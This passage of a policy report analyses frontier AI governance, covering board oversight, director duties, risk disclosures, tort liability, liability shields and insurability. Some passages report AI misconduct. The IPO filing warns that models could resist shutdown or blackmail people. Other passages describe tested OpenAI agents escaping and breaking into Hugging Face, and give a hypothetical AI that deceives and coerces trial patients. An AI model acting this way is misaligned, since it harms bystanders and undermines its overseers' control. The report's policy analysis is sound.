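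Suppose five companies sell similar models, and together the models create a 2% yearly chance of disaster. If one company withdrew, its customers would switch to the other four, and the chance would fall only to 1.9%. Each company could truthfully say that it adds only 0.1 percentage points, even though the full 2% would disappear if all five withdrew. Independent approval is most useful when executives make this argument, because it can justify almost any release and the executives benefit from releasing.

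The safeguard depends on a judgment about whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret its terms. This is a weakness because the officer is also one of the two people whose decision the board and the trust would review.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, suggests that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptable, even if the company decides to proceed. That could help governments, but it would not protect anyone from the model in the meantime.

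#### When Anthropic promises to delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The current policy promises a delay in only two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
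- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. This is a demanding test, and a model could be very dangerous in biology or hacking without meeting it.

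Anthropic says it made the change because the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones paused alone. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). But a promise to pause helps a board resist commercial pressure more than the freedom to pause does, because the board can point to the promise. OpenAI slowed Astra under the kind of commitment that Anthropic had dropped six months earlier.

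#### What the trust can do

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The executives have normally made their decision by then, so a critical review might appear when customers are already using the model.

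The trust has its greatest power indirectly, through the four of seven directors it appoints and can remove. They form a majority of the board and could replace the chief executive, which gives executives a reason to take the trustees' concerns seriously. But using this power would be a slow and drastic way to stop a particular release, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how it could fail.

#### What the founders' votes protect and limit

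Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to the prospectus, the founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many new shares the company issues. They can therefore choose the three directors whom the trust does not appoint, even if every other shareholder votes against them.

This arrangement protects both cautious and reckless decisions by the founders from investors. If the founders delayed a model and the share price halved, no hedge fund could gather enough votes to take over the board. Shareholders who thought the company was moving too fast could not outvote the founders either.

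The trust's four seats are a partial check on the founders. But Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus, in his newsletter thezvi, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If that is right, conscientious, independent trustees could still lack the expertise to challenge a technical risk assessment.

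The prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer, but it is voluntary, and the board can approve changes to it after consulting the trust.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional public company, and has no nonprofit parent or outside trust. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google's own corporate governance bodies review dangerous capabilities. Those bodies have no separate duty to the public that would entitle them to put safety ahead of Alphabet's shareholders, though they may be just as careful as OpenAI's committee.

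### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts give directors wide freedom to take risks. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a proper decision if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the result. It will not hold them liable merely because the decision turned out badly.

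Directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They can breach it in either of two ways:

- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board's attention.
- They set up such a system and then knowingly ignore what it tells them.

Caremark claims are hard to win. The original ruling, quoted in a legal article published by Mondaq, requires a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Most companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware treats a Caremark breach as disloyalty, which a company cannot excuse in advance.

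#### Why monitoring a risk does not mean avoiding it

The Caremark duty concerns what directors know about a risk, not how much risk they accept. Suppose one board receives monthly reports on its model, learns that specialists put the chance of a disaster at 3%, and votes to release it. Another board never asks about safety and releases a model with a 1 in a million chance of one. The first board has probably met its duty of oversight and the second has probably breached it, although the first board's release is 30,000 times as likely to cause a disaster.

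Delaware courts let directors take business risks but expect them to monitor the most important ones. In 2009 a court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have heeded warnings about subprime mortgages, because a bank's exposure to bad loans is a business risk that directors may choose to take. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business.

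Preventing catastrophic harm is as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, so a board that received no reports on it could be sued. A board with a safety committee and regular briefings would be much safer legally, even if it approved a risk that most people would reject. Courts show this restraint because boards would also turn down risks worth taking if judges punished directors for every large risk that went wrong. This reasoning is less convincing when most of the loss would fall on people who never invested in the company.

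State AI laws may make directors' duty of oversight more demanding, because directors are not allowed to knowingly let a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. Once a developer has published a framework under California's law, a director who ignored reports that staff were violating it would be in a worse legal position than one who accepted a lawful risk.

No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim over AI by 14 May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026). The Hugging Face incident could lead to such a claim. A claimant would have to show either that OpenAI had no real system for informing its directors or that the directors knew of the warnings in June and ignored them. Evidence that employees misjudged the warnings would not be enough. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company and not to the people it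 harmed.

#### The latitude of a public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board could cancel a profitable model and openly say it did so to protect the public, without having to argue that caution would raise long-term profits.

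But the law allows directors to choose safety without requiring them to. A board could weigh the same interests, decide that a model's medical benefits justified its dangers, and be equally well protected in court. Members of the public cannot sue over how the board weighs these interests, though shareholders with a large enough stake can.

OpenAI's directors have less latitude than Anthropic's, because they may not consider shareholders' interests when deciding on safety and security. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to court, which gives the public a representative that Anthropic's structure lacks. It would still be hard to prove what a director considered when voting for a release.

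### What 93 pages of risk factors tell an investor

Anthropic's directors had to describe the company's risks publicly when it applied to sell shares. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or about 28%. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, compares this with SpaceX's filing, where risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%.

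According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns of ordinary risks, such as losing important staff or running short of computing power, but also of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. It also says that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

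The filing shows investors that Anthropic considers such harms possible and material to its business. Anthropic also recognises that losses could be correlated, since a serious accident with any developer's model could bring a public backlash and new rules for the whole industry. An investor with shares in several AI companies would therefore be less diversified than the number of companies suggests.

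The length of the list is poor evidence of how large the risks are. American companies must disclose material risks but need not estimate their probability. Adding another paragraph is easy, and a company that leaves out a risk may face a lawsuit if the harm occurs. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks.

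The passages quoted in the two news reports use words such as "could" and "may" and give no probabilities. Analysts expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of an accident that destroyed the company but left the rest of the economy intact were 1 in 10,000, shareholders' expected loss would be about $100 million a year. At 1 in 100, it would be $10 billion. The warning is consistent with either probability, but the higher one would justify a hundred times as much spending on prevention.

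Neither report gives a figure for Anthropic's spending on safety. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because the same engineer's work may make a model both safer and more useful, but even a rough one would let investors see whether safety spending grew as fast as sales. OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring is a partial example of what a company can disclose. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

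Share prices are unlikely to reflect the risk that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case, so an investor choosing between them has no financial reason to study it. Investors have more reason to price in accidents that would ruin one company but leave them alive.

### Boards of companies that only use AI

The board of a bank, hospital or retailer that buys access to a model has a simpler problem than the developer's board. It can limit how much the company depends on the model, and it does not have to decide whether the model should exist.

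The Caremark duty applies to these directors too. The Mondaq article argues that AI is spreading so quickly that even well-run companies may lack the minimum reporting system the duty requires. It recommends a company-wide policy listing approved tools and uses, regular briefings, and a committee explicitly responsible for AI. It also suggests that boards consider requiring at least one committee member to have experience with AI. Lawyers have an interest in selling such advice, but most of these steps are inexpensive. In the article's example, a company's staff used AI to draft answers for an earnings call. One unchecked answer misstated the company's compliance with disclosure rules, which led to an official inquiry and a fall in the share price.

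A company's policies on accuracy do not protect it if its supplier's AI model becomes unavailable. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5, and customers went without it for about 19 days. A board can use that episode in a stress test, which estimates what a specific, severe event would cost the company.

Suppose a company would lose $1 million for each day without its AI model. It could keep a second supplier ready for $1 million a year. That supplier's model would take two days to bring into service and could then do 80% of the work.

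| Length of outage | Loss without a backup | Loss with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1 million | $1 million |
| 7 days | $7 million | $3 million |
| 19 days | $19 million | $5.4 million |

The backup saves $13.6 million in a 19-day outage, so it is worth buying for that purpose alone if the yearly chance of such an outage is above about 7%. For a seven-day outage, the break-even chance is 25%.

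Directors can also decide by setting a risk appetite, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept in pursuit of its goals. If the board will not accept a loss above $10 million from the failure of one supplier, the company can go only 10 days without that supplier if it has no backup, but 42 days if it has one. This limit caps the loss, not its probability, which suits a board that knows its own business much better than it knows the chance of a government halt.

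The second supplier's model may share the same flaw, so the board should also ask how long employees could do the work themselves. For errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, it should ask how often the company checks the model's work. If a model handles 5,000 refunds a day and overpays 2% of them by $500 each, the company loses $50,000 a day. A monthly check would limit the loss to about $1.5 million, and a daily check to about $50,000, whichever supplier the company used.

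## Who pays, and whether liability deters

When an AI system harms people outside the company that built or used it, those people usually have to sue to recover their losses. The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to take care only if victims can win and the developer can pay, and both would be in doubt after a catastrophe.

### What a victim would have to prove

American victims would rely mainly on state tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, because the new AI laws add little to it. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for critical harms, but its successor, SB 53, dropped that provision, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*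 (2026).

A victim could sue under three main standards:

| Standard | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the harm | Courts have not settled what reasonable care means when training or testing a model |
| Product liability | A defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm | A court may not treat a model as a product, and the victim may have to show that a safer design was possible |
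| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An abnormally dangerous activity caused the harm | Courts have applied this standard to activities such as blasting, not to software |

Suppose a model escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To prove negligence, the family would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $1 million isolation system would have removed a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, it would have prevented $5 million in expected harm, and leaving it out was careless. The family would need the developer's internal records to make this argument.

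A product liability claim might fail at once, because the developer had not yet sold the model. Under strict liability, the family would not have to identify a missing precaution, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the death.

The best argument for strict liability is that a court cannot easily tell which safety research a developer should have done but didn't. A developer that must pay for harm whether or not it was careful has a reason to do that research without waiting for a judge to define reasonable care. The objection is that strict liability also makes careful developers pay, and they may then hold back useful models because most of the benefit goes to customers. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that state legislatures could order their courts to apply strict liability to specified AI harms.

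Courts are already hearing arguments over whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases alleging that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida's June lawsuit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

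The AI LEAD Act, which two U.S. senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). An Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, which the privacy group EPIC (2026) supports, would do the same for chatbots under state law.

#### When someone else misused the model

Causation is harder to prove when a criminal used the model. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims in such cases have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the model, and that the criminal's choice does not relieve the developer of responsibility.

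"Probably" means a chance of more than 50%, so a developer can avoid paying for harm that its model did cause. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 15%. Out of 15 successful attacks, ten would have succeeded without the model, so the chance that a given successful attack needed it is a third. Every victim could lose, although the model caused a third of the harm. A typical victim can win on these numbers alone only if the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success. In the earlier ransomware example, AI multiplied that chance by 2.25, so about 56% of successful attacks would have failed without it.

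Real cases also include evidence about the particular attacker, such as chat logs. But an attacker who ran a downloaded model on a private computer would leave no logs with the developer, and one who used several models would make it hard to decide which developer to sue.

Whether a developer is liable for a crime committed with its model depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the crime. A woman suing OpenAI in California says the company knew that her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Victims of a biological attack would be less likely to have evidence that the developer had been warned about the attacker, but they could use the developer's own risk reports to show that it expected this kind of misuse. Using the reports this way is fair, but it gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the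 company to write less down.

### Why the largest harms deter least

A victim who can prove their whole case may still not collect damages. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains how this affects safety. Such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

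Suppose a firm worth $50 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $200 million safeguard would remove the risk.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected liability of the firm | $50 billion ÷ 1,000 | $50 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | | $200 million |

Society would gain $800 million from the safeguard, but the firm would lose $150 million by buying it, so it would decline if it considered only its own finances. A negligence rule would not change that decision. A court would find the firm careless for not buying the safeguard, because it cost less than the harm it would have prevented, but the firm still could not lose more than $50 billion.

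Liability also gives a firm no incentive to adopt measures that would make a disaster smaller but still bankrupt it. If a shutdown system reduced the loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion, it would save society $900 billion, but the firm would gain nothing because it would be bankrupt in either case.

In this example, the safeguard pays for itself if the firm is worth more than $200 billion, so a firm that large would have reason to adopt it. The stock market now values some developers at much more than that. But most of that value is expected future profit, which would disappear after a disaster. The prospect of losing it can deter shareholders, but victims could not collect it. A large company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

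*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds several distortions in the frontier AI industry, including judgment-proofness and "charity hazard", the expectation that the government will step in. If the firm in the example thought it had an even chance of a full rescue, its expected loss would fall from $50 million to $25 million. Trout also argues that markets discipline firms somewhat when a product hurts its own buyers, because those buyers can go elsewhere. Bystanders harmed by an escaped model can't put that pressure on its developer.

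Shavell pointed out that a judgment-proof firm also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the cover would pay for losses the firm would not otherwise bear. Some governments make insurance compulsory for this reason.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. The Institute for Law & AI explains that courts cannot enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe, so they would have to hold developers liable in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In those cases, courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

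Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial that cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part, and the drug injures them. The developer presumably thought the system was safe and was lucky that the failure was small. The patients would receive compensation for their injuries, plus a share of the value of the much larger harm the developer had risked.

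The punitive damages in each case would be:

punitive damages = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- N is the expected harm from events too large for the developer to pay for, judged by what it knew or should have known when it trained or released the model.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own loss.
- C_T is the total expected harm from the model that is small enough to pay for.
- E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, E_P is 0.2.
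- E_A is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

For the firm worth $50 billion, $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm would go unpaid, so N is $950 million. If its model is also expected to cause $100 million of smaller harms, a plaintiff who lost $2 million accounts for 2% of them. If that plaintiff's incident was twice as closely related to the catastrophic risk as the average, the punitive damages would be $950 million × 2% × 2, or $38 million. A customer given a wrong refund would receive almost no punitive damages, because preventing refund errors does little to prevent a catastrophe.

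If every victim sued and the courts estimated the amounts correctly, punitive damages would total $950 million on average. Together with the $50 million of expected liability for the disaster itself, the firm would face the full $1 billion and would buy the $200 million safeguard. A developer that reduced the small harms but not the catastrophic risk would pay less compensation but the same punitive damages, unless it eliminated the small harms entirely.

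#### Too few suitable cases

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that smaller harms correlated with the uninsurable ones may be hard to find. Under Weil's formula, the rarer these cases are, the larger each award must be. If the firm's only potential near miss had a 1% chance of happening, punitive damages would have to be $95 billion to average $950 million, but the firm is worth only $50 billion. The firm could pay only if the chance of a near miss were at least 1.9%. The proposal therefore works for dangers that usually produce small accidents first, but not for a model that behaves well until it causes a disaster.

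Extremely large harms cause the same difficulty. In Weil's clinical trial example, releasing the system created a 1-in-1-million chance of human extinction. At the $13 million per life that American agencies commonly use, the loss of 8 billion lives would be valued at about $104,000 trillion, so a 1-in-1-million chance of it is an expected loss of $104 billion. Damages of that amount, spread over the injured patients' cases, would bankrupt the firm twice over.

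#### Legal limits

American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would apply them to a developer that sincerely thought its system was safe. The U.S. Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The $38 million award in the example is 19 times the plaintiff's loss. A legislature could change the recklessness rule but not the constitutional limit. Trout adds that the change in doctrine would affect all of tort law, not just AI cases.

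#### Unknown probabilities

Courts would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests listing the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and using tests to estimate whether the model is capable of each one and how likely it is to do it. The sum of these estimates would be only a lower bound. Juries would hear expert testimony and choose a figure within the range a reasonable person could have reached.

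If reasonable specialists put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the plaintiff's punitive damages could be anywhere from $380,000 to $38 million. Trout expects the courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and thinks developers might decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than spending on good safeguards.

Anyone who charges for a disaster that has never happened faces this uncertainty, but courts are poorly suited to handle it because different juries would give different answers, years after the developer had made its decision. Trout would prefer that a government agency charge developers a fee in advance, based on a survey of experts.

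### The dispute over liability shields

Weil wants developers to pay more for the risk of a catastrophe, but some lawmakers have proposed reducing their liability. Illinois's SB 3444 went furthest. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), developers would not have been liable under the bill if a frontier model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection extended to chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

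Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected a developer from liability if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The Senate sent the bill to a panel on AI and social media in February and set a committee deadline of 24 April. In July, Illinois enacted a separate transparency and audit law.

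OpenAI's position on the bill changed. In April a spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

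The case for a liability shield is stronger than it sounds in Anthropic's phrase. If liability does little to deter a catastrophe, a state gives up little by waiving it and may get published safety plans in return. A developer would also know its legal position without waiting years for courts in 50 states to define reasonable care.

SB 3444 offered poor terms for that exchange. Munis reports that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan. Weil called it a "very weak requirement" in return for almost complete protection. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove.

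Once a disaster had begun, the developer would also have had no financial reason to keep the damage below the threshold. A careless developer could have owed $900 million for a disaster that destroyed $900 million of property, but nothing for one that destroyed $1.1 billion.

#### The federal proposals

In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House proposes a narrower shield. It asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to an analysis published by Mondaq (2026). States would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud, so it is unclear how far the shield would reach. Congress has not enacted the framework.

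Supporters of such a limit can argue that a developer has no more control over a criminal customer than a carmaker has over a bank robber who uses its car. But a developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, which a carmaker cannot do. After a large attack, the developer may also be the only defendant able to pay damages.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a different view from the framework. He told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and urged Congress not to give the companies a "blank check". Part of this criticism was misdirected. According to FedScoop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations between companies about safety, a much smaller request than immunity for disasters. Bessent's main claim is right for harms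 that a developer can pay for, but liability alone would not persuade the firm to buy the safeguard against the $1 trillion disaster.

Other drafts in Congress would increase liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, which appeared two days before the White House framework, would let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not have to prove that a better one existed (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies in a bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp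 Down On AI Harms*).

The November elections make a broad federal shield less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the bill itself, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

#### Safe harbours for verified developers

Legislators in California, Connecticut and Ohio have considered a compromise in which the state licenses private bodies to verify AI developers, and verified developers get some protection in court. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The FRONTIER Act would also have independent verification organisations review developers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this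 Summer*).

In principle, a verifier could solve the problem that liability cannot, because it could require the $200 million safeguard before the disaster. But a firm would join a voluntary scheme only if joining were worth at least $200 million to it. Protection from liability for the $1 trillion disaster is worth only $50 million to the firm, so the scheme would also have to save it at least $150 million in other ways. If it did this by protecting the firm from ordinary lawsuits, the people with those claims would be paying for the safeguard.

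If verification is a complete defence, a developer has no legal reason to do more than the verifier asks, even when its own staff discover a new danger. If verification only creates a presumption that the developer was careful, victims can still use that discovery to prove otherwise. Developers would value a presumption less than a complete defence. They would also prefer lenient verifiers, so the state would have to be willing to revoke a verifier's licence.

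### How contracts move the loss to customers

A developer can limit much of its liability by contract, without any new law. Contracts for AI services, like those for other software, commonly cap what the supplier owes at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a hospital group pays $2 million a year for a model, and a fault in the model costs it $60 million. Under such a cap, the developer owes at most $2 million and the hospital group bears the rest.

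The caps also protect the developer from correlated losses. If the same fault hit every customer at once, their combined claims under the caps could not exceed one year's revenue.

Liability caps are reasonable when the customer knows more than the developer about the possible loss. The developer cannot tell whether a customer uses its model to write birthday cards or to schedule surgery, and without a cap it would have to charge both for the risk of surgery. A hospital group can keep a backup and buy insurance, but it cannot inspect the model for hidden flaws. The developer can, but the cap leaves it with little at stake under the contract.

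A cap binds only the parties to the contract. An injured patient can still sue both the hospital and the developer, and if the hospital has to pay, the cap may stop it from recovering the money from the developer. Contracts often make exceptions, such as for deliberate wrongdoing, and customers with bargaining power can negotiate better terms. Blackburn's draft would make contract terms that "unreasonably limit liability" unenforceable.

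### What Europe kept and what it dropped

The European Union planned two liability laws for AI and adopted one. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

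The revised Product Liability Directive survived and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether to do so. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely.

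Under the directive, a manufacturer also owes the victim the full amount when a defect and a criminal's act together cause the damage. Manufacturers cannot limit by contract what they owe an injured person, and countries can no longer cap a company's total liability for identical products, as the old rules allowed.

But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that they do not use solely for work. If a faulty model shut down a factory for a week, the owner would have to rely on its contract or on national law. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. This defence could be strong when a frontier model has a hidden flaw. Easier proof also does not help victims if the manufacturer cannot pay.

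### California's suit as a test of foreseeability

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to Reuters, it is the first suit by a state over the cyber attacks. The state argues that OpenAI breached the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. No court has ruled on either claim.

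According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also says the company had warned of AI-powered cyber attacks for nearly a decade.

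OpenAI could reply that a general warning is different from expecting this particular attack. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. By that standard, it was fairly foreseeable that a model trained to break into computers would break into the wrong ones. The state's best evidence is more specific and includes the unexpected messages between agents in May and the suspicious activity that staff noticed in June.

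Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they sound. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), but only the incidents it knew about before the attack could have served as warnings. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" after it happened, so that description does not prove what the company could have foreseen in July. The description would be much more damaging in a lawsuit over the next escape.

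OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That claim could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, although courts sometimes find a whole industry careless. It also makes it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable, since the labs already knew about the problem.

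The case will not show whether a victim could recover damages, because the state is not suing for an injury of its own. It wants court orders to make testing safer, the return of money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation by each entity for every Californian OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. Neither figure depends on how much worse the attack could have been, which is the risk Weil's formula is meant to price.

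## How insurers price, limit or exclude AI losses

Most business insurance policies now in force do not mention AI, so when a company has to pay damages for an AI failure, its insurers may have to cover a loss they never priced. Insurers have begun to cap their coverage of these losses, exclude them or sell separate policies for them.

### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

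| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Finding on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge unless someone systematically checks the output |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A moderate typical claim | Fines and damaged reputations could make typical claims large |
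| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Roughly the same knowledge as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify customers' systems and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
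| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Settled law on what insurers may cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a summary of the assessment. CSIS's claim that AI fails outright on loss frequency is therefore harsher than the assessment it draws on. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, but its most serious objections all concern how to calculate the risk, not the law or the lack of buyers.

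Information asymmetry can destroy an insurance market even when insurers know the average risk. Suppose half of an insurer's customers run careful AI systems with an expected loss of $50,000 a year, and half run careless ones with an expected loss of $150,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $100,000 a year to break even. If the careful customers find that too expensive and leave, the insurer loses an average of $50,000 a year on each remaining customer at that price. In the association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in cover than others. This is consistent with riskier customers wanting insurance more, but those companies may instead have learned what a failure costs.

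The risks of generative AI also differ too much in insurability for a single verdict. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a shorter version of Berliner's list to individual kinds of loss in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They find that hallucination, in which a model states something false, meets every criterion. But the failure of a model that many companies use does not, because the losses are not independent, have no clear upper limit and would be too expensive to insure.

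### What correlation does to capital and price

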